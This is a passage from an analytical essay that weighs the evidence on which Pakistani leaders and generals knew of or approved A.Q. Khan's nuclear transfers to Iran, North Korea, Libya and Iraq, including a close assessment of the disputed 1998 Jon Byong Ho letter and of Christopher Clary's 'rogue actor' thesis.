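Khan's description of the parcel closely matches what Iran says it received in 1987, except for the date. Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, place the supposed promise of bombs in 1989 or 1990, at least two years after the Dubai meeting. They suspect that Khan played down the 1987 deal because he was heavily involved in it. If he was describing the 1987 delivery, Imtiaz cannot have ordered it as Bhutto's adviser, because she did not take office until December 1988.

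There may instead have been a second, similar parcel that Iran never declared. A former Pakistani official told Smith and Warrick that Shamkhani did come to Islamabad believing he had a deal, and that Khan then accelerated secret aid with the knowledge of other top officials. This is the best support for Khan's version, but the official is anonymous and no document backs up the account. Sirohey said he did not recall the meeting, and Beg denied bartering weapons for cash. Albright and Brannan also doubt that Pakistan would have given away bombs when it had so little weapons-grade uranium.

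Khan had an obvious motive for telling the story this way, since he wanted to show that senior officials had approved everything and that he had served the national interest, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (2010). He was also inconsistent. In a 2009 television interview, he boasted that he and other senior officials had been eager for Iran to acquire nuclear weapons and had guided it to suppliers, according to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009). The following year, when The Washington Post reported his written statement, he called the report a "pack of lies", although the newspaper had verified that he wrote the statement.

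Pakistan's government also acknowledged a role for Imtiaz, and for Zafar Niazi, the Bhutto family's dentist. The agreement between Khan and the government supports the claim less than it normally would, because both gained by accusing men who, as Tertrais puts it, were "conveniently dead".

### What the civilian leaders knew

Benazir Bhutto knew of the dealings, by her own account. She said that in 1989 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who became Iran's president that year, told her that Pakistan's military had offered Iran nuclear technology, and that he asked for her approval, which she says she did not give. The refusal makes her look good, but admitting that she knew of the offer is awkward for her because she also complained that the army and the president withheld information from her.

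Beg, by contrast, said that Bhutto told him Iran had offered $4 billion for nuclear technology, and that the two of them played "ping-pong" with the Iranians, each sending them to see the other. Beg and Bhutto agree that she knew about Iran's interest, and since they had no reason to protect each other, that point is fairly secure. Kampani's *Nuclear Watch—Pakistan*, written before Khan's confession, reported that even analysts who blamed the military thought civilian governments had probably not known about its decisions.

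There is little sign that Bhutto was Khan's patron. According to one Pakistani account, Khan asked her to put him in charge of the PAEC, and when she refused he gave his loyalty to Beg and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan. In 1990 he reportedly asked Beg to have her removed. Bhutto said she had forbidden nuclear scientists to leave the country without her written permission. If she did, the order should have left records of Khan's trips.

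Among these leaders, what Ghulam Ishaq Khan knew is the hardest to establish. Tertrais writes that he and Beg "certainly" encouraged A.Q. Khan after Zia's death, though this is mostly an inference from their closeness. The most specific evidence is a report that ISI warned the president of suspicious activities in 1989, and that he merely told A.Q. Khan to be careful. But the warning may have concerned A.Q. Khan's personal profits, which ISI had reportedly known about since 1988, and ISI had an interest in showing that it had done its job. The closest the president came to a denial was the assurance about nuclear exports that he gave Washington in October 1990.

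The evidence from 1991 conflicts on whether President Ghulam Ishaq Khan supported or opposed the deal with Iran. According to Oakley, he and Sharif together told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry it out. In another account, the president asked Sharif to approve the deal and dropped it only when Sharif refused. Sharif rejected the deal in both accounts.

The talks may have continued after Beg left in August 1991. According to *Pakistan Iran nuclear links* (2007), a post on the blog Uskowi on Iran, his successor, General Asif Nawaz, agreed with Rafsanjani to exchange nuclear weapons technology for oil. The post summarizes a newspaper's report on the IISS study, so it may omit some of the study's qualifications. Tertrais says only that Nawaz travelled to Tehran in November 1991. Nawaz denied any nuclear transfers to third countries.

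Sharif is open to a different criticism, over A.Q. Khan's travel to Iran. The chronology in Sokolski's volume lists visits in 1991 and 1992, both while Sharif was prime minister. Tertrais reports that A.Q. Khan could tell a prime minister that he needed to go to Iran for reasons of national security, "and that would be enough". But Sharif had just heard an army chief propose selling nuclear technology to Iran, so he had good reason to ask what the head of the enrichment laboratory was doing there.

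### Who knew about the main deliveries?

By the time the 500 sets of P-1 parts began to reach Iran in 1994, Beg, Ghulam Ishaq Khan and Sharif had left office. Bhutto was prime minister again, General Abdul Waheed Kakar was army chief, and army headquarters coordinated the nuclear programme. Tertrais argues that the contacts between the two governments were so extensive that several key authorities must have known about the deliveries. However, most of the contacts he documents took place in 1991. His best evidence for the later period is Bhutto's confirmation that Pakistan's rulers had debated an offer, which doesn't show that they knew of the shipments.

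The known deliveries look more like private trade than state policy. Iran says that in 1993 the network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative. The IAEA could not confirm who started the talks, but the goods came largely from Libya's order, which suggests that suppliers were moving stock between customers. A state carrying out a strategic bargain would be less likely to do that, though a state laboratory getting rid of surplus machines might.

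The payments were also small. Smith and Warrick report that, according to Malaysian police, Khan's associates received $3 million for the parts, while ISI put Iran's payment at $5 million, for drawings. Some of the money went into a Dubai account in the name of Haider Zaman, an alias that Khan also used on a government-issued passport. The passport shows that somebody in government helped him travel under a false name, but he could have needed one to buy parts for Pakistan. Beg's supposed bargain was worth between $4 billion and $20 billion, depending on the source. The $3 million was less than a thousandth of even the lowest figure, so it was hardly payment for the deal that Beg had discussed.

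Khan's own account supports the same reading. He said that he met Iranian scientists in 1994 or 1995, heard them complain about their lack of progress and then agreed to send centrifuge parts. As Smith and Warrick tell it, he named no superior who had told him to. Khan readily blamed others, so the omission is some evidence that he made the decision himself.

The argument that officials knew is that used P-1 centrifuges from KRL would have had to leave a guarded site in large numbers. But Khan paid KRL's security officials, so he could have removed the parts without a general's help if nobody at army headquarters checked what the laboratory did with its old machines.

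### Placing the leaders on the scale

Much of the evidence concerns proposals, but the scale of involvement measures exports. A leader who discussed a sale that never happened did not authorise an export, so the table lists the talks separately from the transfers of parts.

| Leader | Talks with Iran | Parts that reached Iran | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zia | Approved civil cooperation; reportedly refused more | 1987: probably negligence or concealment | Weak; the witnesses spoke after his death |
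| Beg | Negotiated for a faction, without the prime minister's consent | No direct evidence that he approved either delivery | Fairly firm on the talks, weak on the parts |
| Ghulam Ishaq Khan | Knew; may have backed the 1991 deal or helped to stop it | None known while he was president | Weak; one reported warning suggests toleration |
| Bhutto | Knew of an offer; says she refused it | 1994–96: toleration or negligence | Firm that she knew of an offer, weak on the parts |
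| Sharif | Knew of Beg's proposal and refused it | None known in his first term | Fairly firm |
| Kakar | No direct evidence | 1994–96: toleration or negligence | Very weak; rests on his position |

These placements depend on Iran having declared everything it received. The IAEA cautiously endorsed Iran's account of the years from 1987 to 1993, calling it "not inconsistent" with its own findings. If Iran concealed a delivery from around 1990, Beg would be the obvious person to have approved it, and Khan's story about Imtiaz would be much more credible. Iran would have had a reason to hide such a delivery, because receiving a shipment after requesting finished bombs would badly damage its claim that its programme was peaceful.

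## Were Pakistani generals involved in the transfers to North Korea?

Some Pakistani generals were probably involved, but almost all the evidence that a general approved the export of centrifuges comes from Khan. He attributed his instructions on Iran to an adviser who had since died, but on North Korea he accused a living man, General Jehangir Karamat, army chief from 1996 to 1998, and said he had personally handed Karamat cash.

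Few people now dispute that the transfers took place. The Congressional Research Service (2006) concluded that official American statements left little doubt about the cooperation, but that significant details about the Pakistani government's role were missing.

### Missiles, cash and centrifuges

Pakistan wanted missiles that could reach most of India, and North Korea sold them. Tertrais, in Sokolski's volume, writes that the two countries agreed on a defence package when Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993. The army knew about this trade. Khan wrote in *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, his 2004 statement to Pakistani investigators, that the prime minister and the army chief approved a contract for a missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres. North Korean engineers then had official permission to stay at Kahuta and teach KRL's staff to make the components. They worked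 mainly in two machine shops that also produced centrifuges, and some of them took an interest in the other work. Whoever approved their stay therefore gave foreign weapons engineers a close view of Pakistan's secret centrifuges.

Accounts differ on what Pakistan gave North Korea in exchange for missiles. In the late 1990s the American government believed that Pakistan had traded centrifuge technology for them. Bhutto insisted that Pakistan had paid money. According to Dawn, Musharraf's memoir also describes cash payments between the governments and says there was no official policy of sending nuclear technology in return. Tertrais thinks the story is more complicated because the nuclear exports seem to have begun well after the missile imports. A shortage of foreign currency may have led Pakistan to start trading technology for missiles, and a former aide to Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder,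 dated that deal to the summer of 1996.

Trading centrifuges for missiles would implicate the army as an institution, because the officers who managed the missile contract would have had to know why Pakistan was paying less money than it owed. If Pakistan paid for the missiles in full, the centrifuges look like a separate sale by Khan or by whoever took the money for them. Pakistan's payment records could settle the question, but the government has not published them.

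Khan's statement fits the cash version better, because he writes that in 1996 army headquarters was behind on its payments and the North Koreans were trying to collect. American officials told The Washington Post that they had heard of this dispute, according to the report reprinted in North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*. But the debt would also have given Pakistan a reason to offer something other than money, so a cash deal could have turned into a partial swap.

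Khan adds that the North Koreans taught his laboratory to make krytrons, the switches at issue in the 1984 Houston smuggling case. Pakistan's bomb programme therefore gained from the exchange even if nobody above Khan approved it.

### Khan's account of the money

Khan's account begins with somebody at headquarters advising General Kang Tae Yun, North Korea's representative in Islamabad, to bribe a Pakistani general named Ziauddin to get the overdue money released. Khan writes that Kang gave Ziauddin a suitcase containing half a million dollars, but Ziauddin told the army chief, General Kakar, and they gave it back.

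Karamat, then a senior officer at headquarters, heard about this and telephoned Khan to ask for the same half million for "secret army funds", promising to release the payments in return. Khan says he delivered the cash. Karamat asked for more after he had become army chief. Kang's superiors offered another $2.5 million if Pakistan would help them with enrichment, and Karamat told Khan to go ahead. Khan had his staff prepare 20 old P-1 centrifuges, and when the North Koreans also asked for four P-2s, Karamat approved those too. Khan took the remaining money to Army House, the chief's official residence. In a separate narrative for Simon Henderson, the journalist who received his papers, Khan described carrying the cash in a canvas bag and three cartons, one of them with fruit on top.

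The story reflects well on Kakar and Ziauddin, which counts slightly in its favour, since someone who only wanted to smear the army could have left them out. But the same paragraph includes the implausible tale of Soviet plutonium, so the story's vivid detail does not guarantee that it is true.

Khan accused General Karamat early and kept to the same sum. In *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, dated 10 December 2003, weeks before his arrest, he wrote that Karamat "took $3 million through me from the N Koreans" and had asked him to supply drawings and machines. Pakistan's inquiry had already begun, so Khan was preparing a defence, and he told his wife to give the details to Henderson and a Dutch newspaper if the government turned on him. The claim became public in 2009 without Karamat's name, according to The National's *Pakistan's father of the atomic bomb criticised military in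 a letter*.

### The letter of 15 July 1998

In July 2011 The Washington Post published a document that seemed to corroborate Khan's account. It is a one-page letter in English, dated 15 July 1998 and marked "Secret", and it bears the signature of Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party who had long managed its arms trade. The writer tells Khan that "the 3 millions dollars have already been paid" to Karamat, and that Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan, a colleague of Karamat's, has received half a million dollars and three sets of diamonds and rubies. He asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a Mr Yon, who will fly them home on the plane that brings the next missile parts. Waraich (2011) pointed out in *Scientist claims North Korea paid Pakistan for nuclear secrets* that the letter never mentions nuclear technology. So even if the letter is genuine, Khan's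 statement is still needed to explain what the money bought.

Khan gave the letter to Henderson in 2007, according to The New York Times' *Pakistani Army Linked, in Letter, to Nuclear Sale* (2011). Henderson suspected that Khan saw it as an insurance policy. Henderson lacked the means to authenticate it, so he passed it to The Post, which could not verify it either.

Some American officials thought the letter was genuine. One told The Post that it contained accurate details of sensitive matters known to only a handful of people in Pakistan, North Korea and the United States. Another said that government experts had concluded that the signature appeared authentic. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, said that other North Korean notes he had seen also typically lacked a letterhead, and that senior Pakistanis had told him of similar payments.

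The letter's accurate inside details rule out forgery by an outsider, but not by Khan, who was one of the few people who knew them. The signature is better evidence that the letter is genuine, though Khan had dealt with Jon for years and could have had other examples of it to copy.

Supporters of the letter therefore rely on the details that Khan would have had no reason to invent. Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) includes an analysis by an unnamed specialist, who noticed that the letter makes Khan the main person dealing with the North Koreans and shipping parts abroad, even though by then he was claiming that foreign suppliers had acted independently of him. But Khan had already said in his 2004 statement that he negotiated with Kang, carried the cash and had the machines prepared, so the letter's account of his dealings with North Korea did him no new harm.

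The specialist's other example is harder to explain if the letter was forged. Weeks before the date on the letter, a gunman in Islamabad killed Kang's wife. The letter writer says he is certain that Kang was the real target and has "no doubt" that the CIA, South Korean agents and "your ISI" were involved. Khan wanted to prove that the army had backed him, and a forger with that aim would hardly have accused the army's best-known intelligence service of trying to murder Khan's partner.

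Several features of the letter cast doubt on its authenticity. Tad Farrell, who runs a website on North Korea, collected them in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?* (2011). After 1997 North Korean correspondence used the country's own Juche calendar, sometimes with the ordinary date beside it, but this letter has only the ordinary date. Its English is more natural than that of North Korea's best official translators. Fitzpatrick noticed phrases such as "I am hoping", which he found more typical of South Asian English. The letter also leaves out the apostrophe in "Korean Workers' Party", an omission he had never seen in a North Korean document.

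Critics also asked why anyone would put a bribe in writing. The specialist answered that a trusted courier carried the letter by hand, and that its main purpose was to introduce Mr Yon as Kang's successor. A buyer still waiting for goods would also have had reason to mention the payment. Even so, if Khan had delivered the $3 million himself, he did not need Jon to tell him that Karamat had been paid. The sentence makes sense as a reminder that it was time to deliver, but it would also make sense in a document written for someone other than Khan to read.

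The letter names Zulfiqar Khan, but A.Q. Khan's 2004 statement does not. Zulfiqar Khan gave this difference as one reason to dismiss the letter, in remarks to a news agency that Dawn carried. It could equally be a sign that the letter is real, since a forger working from his own story would probably have named the same people.

This evidence is not decisive, and the odds that the letter is genuine seem close to even. Jon could have confirmed or disowned it, but North Korea's government never answered The Post's questions. If the letter is a forgery, the case against Karamat loses its only written support from outside Pakistan. Khan's own accusation, which predates the letter's first known appearance, would be unaffected.

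### The generals' denials

Karamat called the allegations "malicious with no truth in them whatsoever". He said that he had no power to delay or approve payments to North Korea and "would have to be mad" to permit such a transfer. It is hard to believe that an army chief had no influence over a major missile contract, especially since Karamat visited North Korea in 1997, according to the chronology in Sokolski's volume. But the missile trade could explain that visit without any nuclear transfer.

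Zulfiqar Khan's denial was more specific. He said that the two governments had made the missile agreement before he came to army headquarters, that there was no dispute with North Korea while he was there, and that he had never handled such contracts. His denial is consistent with what Americans had heard about a dispute over payments if that dispute ended before he arrived.

Pakistani officials told The Post that they had searched Karamat's accounts and found no trace of the money. But Khan said the cash was for secret army funds, so a search of the general's own accounts would probably have found nothing even if the story were true. ISI questioned Karamat in 2004 and published no findings. Ten months later Musharraf made him ambassador to Washington. The appointment prompted American intelligence to look again at reports that Karamat had sold nuclear equipment, but the inquiry was inconclusive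 because he denied the reports and nobody could question Khan.

### Corruption or policy?

If Karamat did take the money, that suggests the army was not behind Khan, although Khan presented the payments as proof that it was. People bribe an official to get a decision that his institution has not made and might refuse. If Pakistan's leaders had already decided to send centrifuges to North Korea, the North Koreans would not have needed to bribe individual generals.

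The form of the alleged payments fits this too. The specialist on Arms Control Wonk argued that money owed to the state would have gone to a functionary, not to two senior generals, and that no government department takes payment in diamonds and rubies. David Albright told the Associated Press that the letter showed Khan to be a "rogue agent" who supplied North Korea without official approval. That goes too far if Karamat agreed to the transfer, because Khan would then have had the consent of the most powerful officer in the country. On the scale of involvement, the transfer would count as approved by one faction. Pakistan could still be legally responsible, since an official who takes a bribe is still acting as an official.

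Khan's phrase "secret army funds" complicates this. The army kept secret accounts, some of them for covert operations in Kashmir, the territory Pakistan disputes with India. If the $3 million went there, the army as an institution profited from the sale, and calling it a bribe would be misleading. But Khan could know only what Karamat had told him about where the money went, and a corrupt general would have had reason to claim that it was for the army.

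The accusation against ISI also makes central direction less likely, provided the letter is genuine, because it shows that Kang, North Korea's chief buyer, thought ISI was trying to stop him. He evidently did not believe he was dealing with a united Pakistani state. This inference depends little on whether ISI really tried to kill him. *For the Love of Money* (Henderson, 2011) reports that a military inquiry blamed an accidental shot by a neighbour's cook. The most common theory is that ISI had Kang's wife killed because it believed she was informing Western intelligence about the trade, in which case ISI would have been protecting the relationship.

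ISI's hostility would not clear Karamat, though. According to Tertrais, ISI reported directly to Musharraf from 1999, after Karamat had left office. In 1998 an army chief could have made a private arrangement that ISI did not know about and would have obstructed.

### Who controlled the aircraft?

American intelligence officials never accepted that Khan had acted without the army's knowledge, mainly because he had used military planes. They told The New York Times it was inconceivable that he could have used them regularly without the country's military leaders knowing. The letter also refers to an "Airforce Boeing" that Khan was able to send to North Korea.

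The planes are good evidence that the army knew about the flights, but much weaker evidence that it knew about the centrifuges, because the missile trade gave the same aircraft a legitimate reason to fly the route, as Tertrais points out. The same objection applies to a flight that Sanger (2002) reports in *In North Korea and Pakistan, Deep Roots of Nuclear Barter*. American intelligence tracked a Pakistani C-130, a military transport plane, as it loaded missile parts at a North Korean airfield in July 2002. The flight shows that the military was still collecting missile parts under Musharraf, but what the plane carried to North Korea is unknown.

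Khan wrote in 2004 that the North Koreans took the centrifuges home on the North Korean planes that had brought missile parts, and that security staff were always present to check the cargo. If those were KRL's guards, their presence proves little, since they worked for Khan. When asked about the destruction of gate passes, he admitted advising his staff not to keep papers that could implicate Pakistan in transfers to North Korea, and said he was protecting the country. He may also have got rid of the best evidence for his own defence, because a gate pass could have carried the signature of whoever had authorised the load.

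### The search of 2000

By his own account, Musharraf grew suspicious of Khan soon after becoming army chief. In 1999 he questioned Khan about reports that North Korean nuclear experts had received secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL, and Khan denied it. Later he heard that a chartered plane going to North Korea to collect conventional missiles would carry "irregular" cargo for Khan, and he authorised a raid. Somebody warned Khan's people, so they never loaded the cargo, according to the summary of Musharraf's memoir in CBS News' *Khan*. Tertrais says ISI carried out the search in 2000, and finds the official claim that Pakistan discovered Khan's dealings only then "not convincing".

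In 1998 Washington asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to stop nuclear transfers to North Korea, and Sharif promised only that Pakistan would not hand over nuclear weapons. President Clinton reportedly raised Khan's North Korean connections when he visited Islamabad in 2000. Pakistan's leaders had therefore received specific warnings from abroad as well as from their own intelligence service.

The search still counts in Musharraf's favour if it happened as he described. A leader who had ordered the shipment would have had no reason to raid the plane except to create an alibi, and an alibi would have been more useful if he had publicised it at the time. The tip-off suggests that Khan had a friend among the people who knew about the raid, which is evidence that someone in the security services was protecting him, though not necessarily anyone at the top. Musharraf then left Khan as head of KRL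 until March 2001, which is harder to defend.

### Khan's accusation of 2008

In July 2008 Khan told the Associated Press that a North Korean plane had taken used P-1 centrifuges out of Pakistan in 2000. He said that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading and that the army had "complete knowledge" of it. He also said that no equipment could leave without clearance from ISI and the Strategic Plans Division, whose officers were at the airport, though he was not. He only inferred that Musharraf had approved the shipment, saying it "must have gone with his consent".

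Later that day Khan was vaguer, telling a Pakistani television channel that people knew the consignment had gone in "a military aircraft or a foreign country's plane", Dawn reported. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with his 2004 statement. There he wrote that Karamat had approved everything and that Musharraf had ordered the North Koreans to leave at once, after which KRL had no more contact with them. But he wrote that statement for Musharraf's investigators, and by 2008 he could safely accuse Musharraf.

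Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, head of the Strategic Plans Division, responded to the accusation by telling reporters that it was "absolutely wrong" to say that Musharraf or the army had known of the shipment or supervised it. But he confirmed that Khan's network had sent a dozen centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, and one more several years earlier, according to Agence France-Presse. "Technically, yes it happened in his tenure," he said of Musharraf. Kidwai's date deserves more trust than his denial, because he had every reason to deny the army's involvement but none to place the shipment under Musharraf, when his own organisation was supposed to be overseeing KRL.

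### How many machines, and under whom?

Musharraf's accounts of the number of centrifuges varied. In 2005 he told The New York Times that Khan had exported "probably a dozen", according to Agence France-Presse's *Musharraf* (2005). When a Japanese news agency asked him about reports of 20, he confirmed that Khan had passed on centrifuges, "parts and complete", but could not remember the number, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea*. His 2006 memoir gives the number as "nearly two dozen", including P-2s.

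| Account | Machines | When they left |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's statement, 2004 | 20 P-1s and 4 P-2s | After Karamat became army chief in 1996 |
| Musharraf, interview, 2005 | "Probably a dozen" | Not given |
| Musharraf, memoir, 2006 | "Nearly two dozen", including P-2s | Not given |
| Tertrais, 2008 | Not settled | 1997–1999, with other transfers until about July 2002 |
| Kidwai, 2008 | 13 | One in the 1990s, a dozen in 2000 |

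Musharraf's later figure is close to Khan's total of 24, but it probably came from Khan's interrogation, so it is not independent confirmation. The ISI report that Pakistan circulated to Western agencies, where an official count would be expected, does not mention North Korea, according to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*. This omission protected the army, whose missile contract had brought the North Koreans to Kahuta.

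Two dozen centrifuges could not make a useful amount of bomb fuel, but engineers could copy them. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker a hall with more than 1,000 centrifuges, which he judged to be close to the P-2. The P-2s also bear on whether the generals approved the transfers. Khan could describe the P-1s as obsolete, and perhaps nobody at headquarters was counting them. The P-2s were not surplus, so four missing ones would have been harder to overlook or explain.

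If the machines left between 1997 and 1999, most of them could have gone while Karamat was army chief and before the Strategic Plans Division existed. Khan's story of a paid approval would then fit the dates. If a dozen left in 2000, as Kidwai said, Karamat had been out of office for more than a year, and Musharraf was running the country. By then Musharraf had questioned Khan about North Korea, and in the same year he ordered the search of a plane bound for Pyongyang. The only evidence that Musharraf approved the shipment is Khan's inference. The evidence for negligence is much stronger, and if the machines left after the failed search, that negligence came close to toleration.

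## How strong is the case that Khan acted on his own?

The case is strong for Libya, reasonable for an offer that Khan apparently made to Iraq, and much harder to make for Iran and North Korea. Its best-known defender is the American political scientist Christopher Clary. In spring 2004, Clary compared the state policy and rogue scientist theories and thought neither was coherent. By December 2005, he had concluded in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight" (Clary, 2005).

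Clary's main claims were that KRL was so autonomous that Khan could export without asking anyone, that Khan and his partners took the profits, and that the state had no good reason to take part because the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small", as Dawn quoted the thesis. Clary also wrote that there was no proof the state had known of the transfers. That was fair in 2005, but much evidence has come out since.

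### Khan's autonomy

Clary presents good evidence that Khan had autonomy. Pakistani agencies screened people who joined the nuclear establishment, but each organisation vouched for its own senior officials, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. The army put officers close to retirement in charge of security at KRL, and officers thinking about their next job had a reason to leave him alone. Civilian leaders were no better placed to check him. According to Hibbs (2008), a journalist who covered the nuclear industry, Benazir Bhutto said off the record that she was "not in charge" of technical decisions about enrichment, which she left to Khan, the PAEC and, ultimately, the military leaders responsible for the security of nuclear sites.

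All this shows that Khan could have exported centrifuges without permission, but not that he did. Somebody also had to keep giving him that freedom. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment wrote in January 2004 that "protecting Pakistan's nuclear assets" had become a byword for protecting Khan and KRL from any accountability. If Bhutto was right that the generals had the last word on security, they probably provided much of that protection.

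Khan's autonomy is also a weaker explanation for the last few years of the trade, because KRL came under formal military control in February 2000. Clary recalls Musharraf telling CNN that the army could account for "even a bolt of a rifle". When the interviewer asked how nuclear technology could then have left without his knowledge, Musharraf replied that it was in computers, on paper and in people's minds. That could explain how drawings left unnoticed, but it is a poor explanation for centrifuges.

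### Who profited

Clary cites the bank accounts that Khan and his partners held in Pakistan, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere as evidence of who gained from the trade. Musharraf (2006) agreed in *In the Line of Fire* that Khan "did it all for money". The European middlemen had the same motive. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes the IISS study's finding that exports offered them much more money than Pakistan's own purchases had.

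Gordon Corera doubts that greed explains Khan himself. He told the Carnegie Council that Khan could have grown very rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's purchases, without the risks of selling nuclear technology. He thinks Khan resented a system in which a few nuclear-armed states denied the bomb to everyone else. The 1987 sale to Iran slightly supports Corera's view, because Khan received less than a quarter of the roughly $3 million that Iran paid for the designs.

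Khan's profit motive is weaker evidence that he acted alone than it seems. He could have got rich by selling state property behind his superiors' backs, or by selling it with a general's permission and sharing the money. If he carried $3 million to General Karamat, as he claimed, then he had approval as well as profit. His wealth would not have alerted an honest superior to the exports either, because the superior could assume that he was skimming from the import budget.

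### What Pakistan stood to gain

Clary's cost-benefit argument is the most interesting of the three. His 2004 article put Libya's payments at between $50 million and $100 million, spread over several years. Even the higher figure is about a thirtieth of Pakistan's annual defence budget at the time, which was nearly $3 billion. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for at most 40 missiles. If Pakistan was selling the means to make a bomb in order to fund its army, Clary wrote, it was getting "chump change". He was almost as sceptical about North Korea. By 1997 Pakistan already had better missile technology from China, and he doubted that a shortage of foreign currency had left it with no other way to pay.

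But Pakistan's leaders probably traded centrifuge technology at least once, with China. In Arms Control Today's *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*, Michael Krepon reviews *Eating Grass* (2012), Feroz Khan's history of the Pakistani bomb. The book confirms that China supplied highly enriched uranium, 40 tons of heavy water, 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges and a weapon design. A.Q. Khan has said that Pakistan helped Chinese scientists with centrifuges in return, and Krepon thinks Feroz Khan's account supports this. So the leadership was willing to share the technology when it got enough in return. On Clary's figures, Libya paid too little, which is a good reason to doubt that the state arranged the Libyan deal but a weaker reason to doubt that it arranged the others.

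Clary's calculation treats Pakistan as a single decision-maker weighing what the country stood to gain and lose. It leaves open the possibility that someone with power over KRL was weighing his own gains and losses, since a sum that is trivial to a defence ministry can matter a lot to one officer.

The calculation was different again for a leader who only suspected what Khan was doing. Confronting him meant a public outcry and perhaps the loss of suppliers Pakistan still needed. Doing nothing had no immediate drawback, and the risk of exposure must have seemed remote, since foreign governments had been failing to stop Khan's purchases since the 1970s. So the argument that the exports were a bad bargain for Pakistan is a reason to doubt that a leader ordered them, but hardly a reason to doubt that one tolerated them.

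### Libya

Libya is the best example of Khan working for himself. The fullest record, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), begins with an offer that Khan made in January 1984, which Libya turned down as too demanding. Khan was therefore already trying to sell while Zia still controlled Pakistan's whole nuclear programme, before the divided leadership that Feroz Khan blames for the exports.

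Libya did not disclose this offer for years, even after it promised full openness. According to Arms Control Today's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya first told the IAEA that it decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with Khan's help. It changed this account in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network contradicted it. The revised account traces Libya's first, disappointing purchase of P-1 drawings and components to meetings between late 1989 and January 1991. The UN embargo of 1992 halted the rest of that deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

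Khan left KRL in March 2001, partway through the later deliveries. The P-1s of 1997, the two sample P-2s and about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas, sent in September 2000 and February 2001, were delivered before he left. A machine workshop followed in late 2001, weapon design documents around the end of that year, and then most of the P-2 parts. The IAEA lists suppliers in 13 countries, including Pakistan, Liechtenstein and South Korea. In this last phase, however, most of the manufacturing took place in private workshops that Pakistani guards could not have inspected.

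The goods Libya received fit Fitzpatrick's view that the Libyan sales were almost entirely private business. The 20 assembled P-1s were complete, and Libya got one running by October 2000, but the much larger P-2 order arrived without rotors. Musharraf writes that Khan knew Libya lacked the technology to make rotors, and that the network sold Libya the other parts anyway. This may be too harsh, because the workshop was supposed to make parts that Libya could not buy. Still, a government that wanted Libya to have a bomb would have worried about the missing rotors, which KRL knew how to make.

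The best argument for a state motive is that Pakistan was repaying Libya, which helped to finance its nuclear programme in the 1970s. Estimates of the Libyan money in Krepon's review range from $100 million to $500 million. In 1976 an American official mentioned an intelligence report that Libya expected some unspecified nuclear cooperation in return. Tertrais, in Sokolski's volume, suggests that Khan and others may have seen the exports as "payback time". But Libya paid again for what it got, which would be unusual if the exports were repayment. If Pakistan did promise cooperation, Khan probably used the promise as a sales pitch.

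Two of the deliveries, including the 1997 shipment to Libya, don't fit the idea that Khan ran a private business beyond Pakistan's reach. Inspectors found particles of low and highly enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, compared them with the centrifuge parts that Pakistan sent to Vienna in 2005, and concluded that the contamination had come in with foreign equipment, as Libya said. This finding and Tahir's statement that the first machines came from Pakistan make it very likely that those machines came from KRL.

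The other is the uranium hexafluoride gas that Libya received. Tertrais puts the cylinder that arrived in February 2001 at 1.7 tonnes. Tahir told the Royal Malaysia Police that, according to Khan, the gas had gone to Libya by air from Pakistan in about 2001. If that was the February cylinder, somebody loaded nearly two tonnes of controlled material onto an aircraft in Pakistan a year after the army had taken formal control of KRL. A warning at the gate should have been enough to stop it. American officials believed the gas came from North Korea instead, which would clear Pakistan's guards of letting it through. The IAEA compared the gas's impurities with historical samples and found no match. It also traced the cylinders' route but did not publish it.

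The Libyan case supports Clary's view on authorisation, since nobody has produced any sign that a Pakistani leader approved the deal. It gives much weaker support to the army's reputation for vigilance.

### The offer to Iraq

The offer to Iraq came through an intermediary in October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. UN inspectors found the paperwork in 1995 at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) gives the price as $5 million in advance and a 10% commission on all materials. Iraqi intelligence code-named the scheme "A B", for atomic bomb. In the memorandum published by the Wilson Center, the Iraqi officers recorded the motive as profit for Khan and the intermediary.

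Several details point away from the Pakistani state. The intermediary, Malik Zahid, said he worked for a company owned by Khan's brother, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*. The goods were to pass through a company of Khan's in Dubai. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) quotes a promise that two or three Pakistani scientists "could be persuaded to resign" and go to Iraq. A government lending its scientists would not have to persuade them to resign, although it might prefer that they did so that it could deny sending them.

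Khan's likeliest patron, General Beg, would also have had reason to object to arming Iraq. Tertrais argues that it would have been illogical for Beg, who wanted an alliance with Iran, to help a country that had just fought Iran for eight years. Khan seems to have had no objection to offering both countries the same technology. An arms dealer would behave this way, and it is hard to think of a Pakistani strategy that would have required it.

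The main weakness in this evidence is that Khan may not have known about the offer. The documents record what Zahid told the Iraqis, and a swindler could have used Khan's name to collect $5 million. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran Iraq's bomb programme, wanted to see a sample of the designs but never received one. Khan and the Pakistani government denied the offer in the late 1990s, and the IAEA could not establish whether it was authentic. If the offer was real, it is probably the clearest case of Khan selling on his own account.

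### Where was the PAEC?

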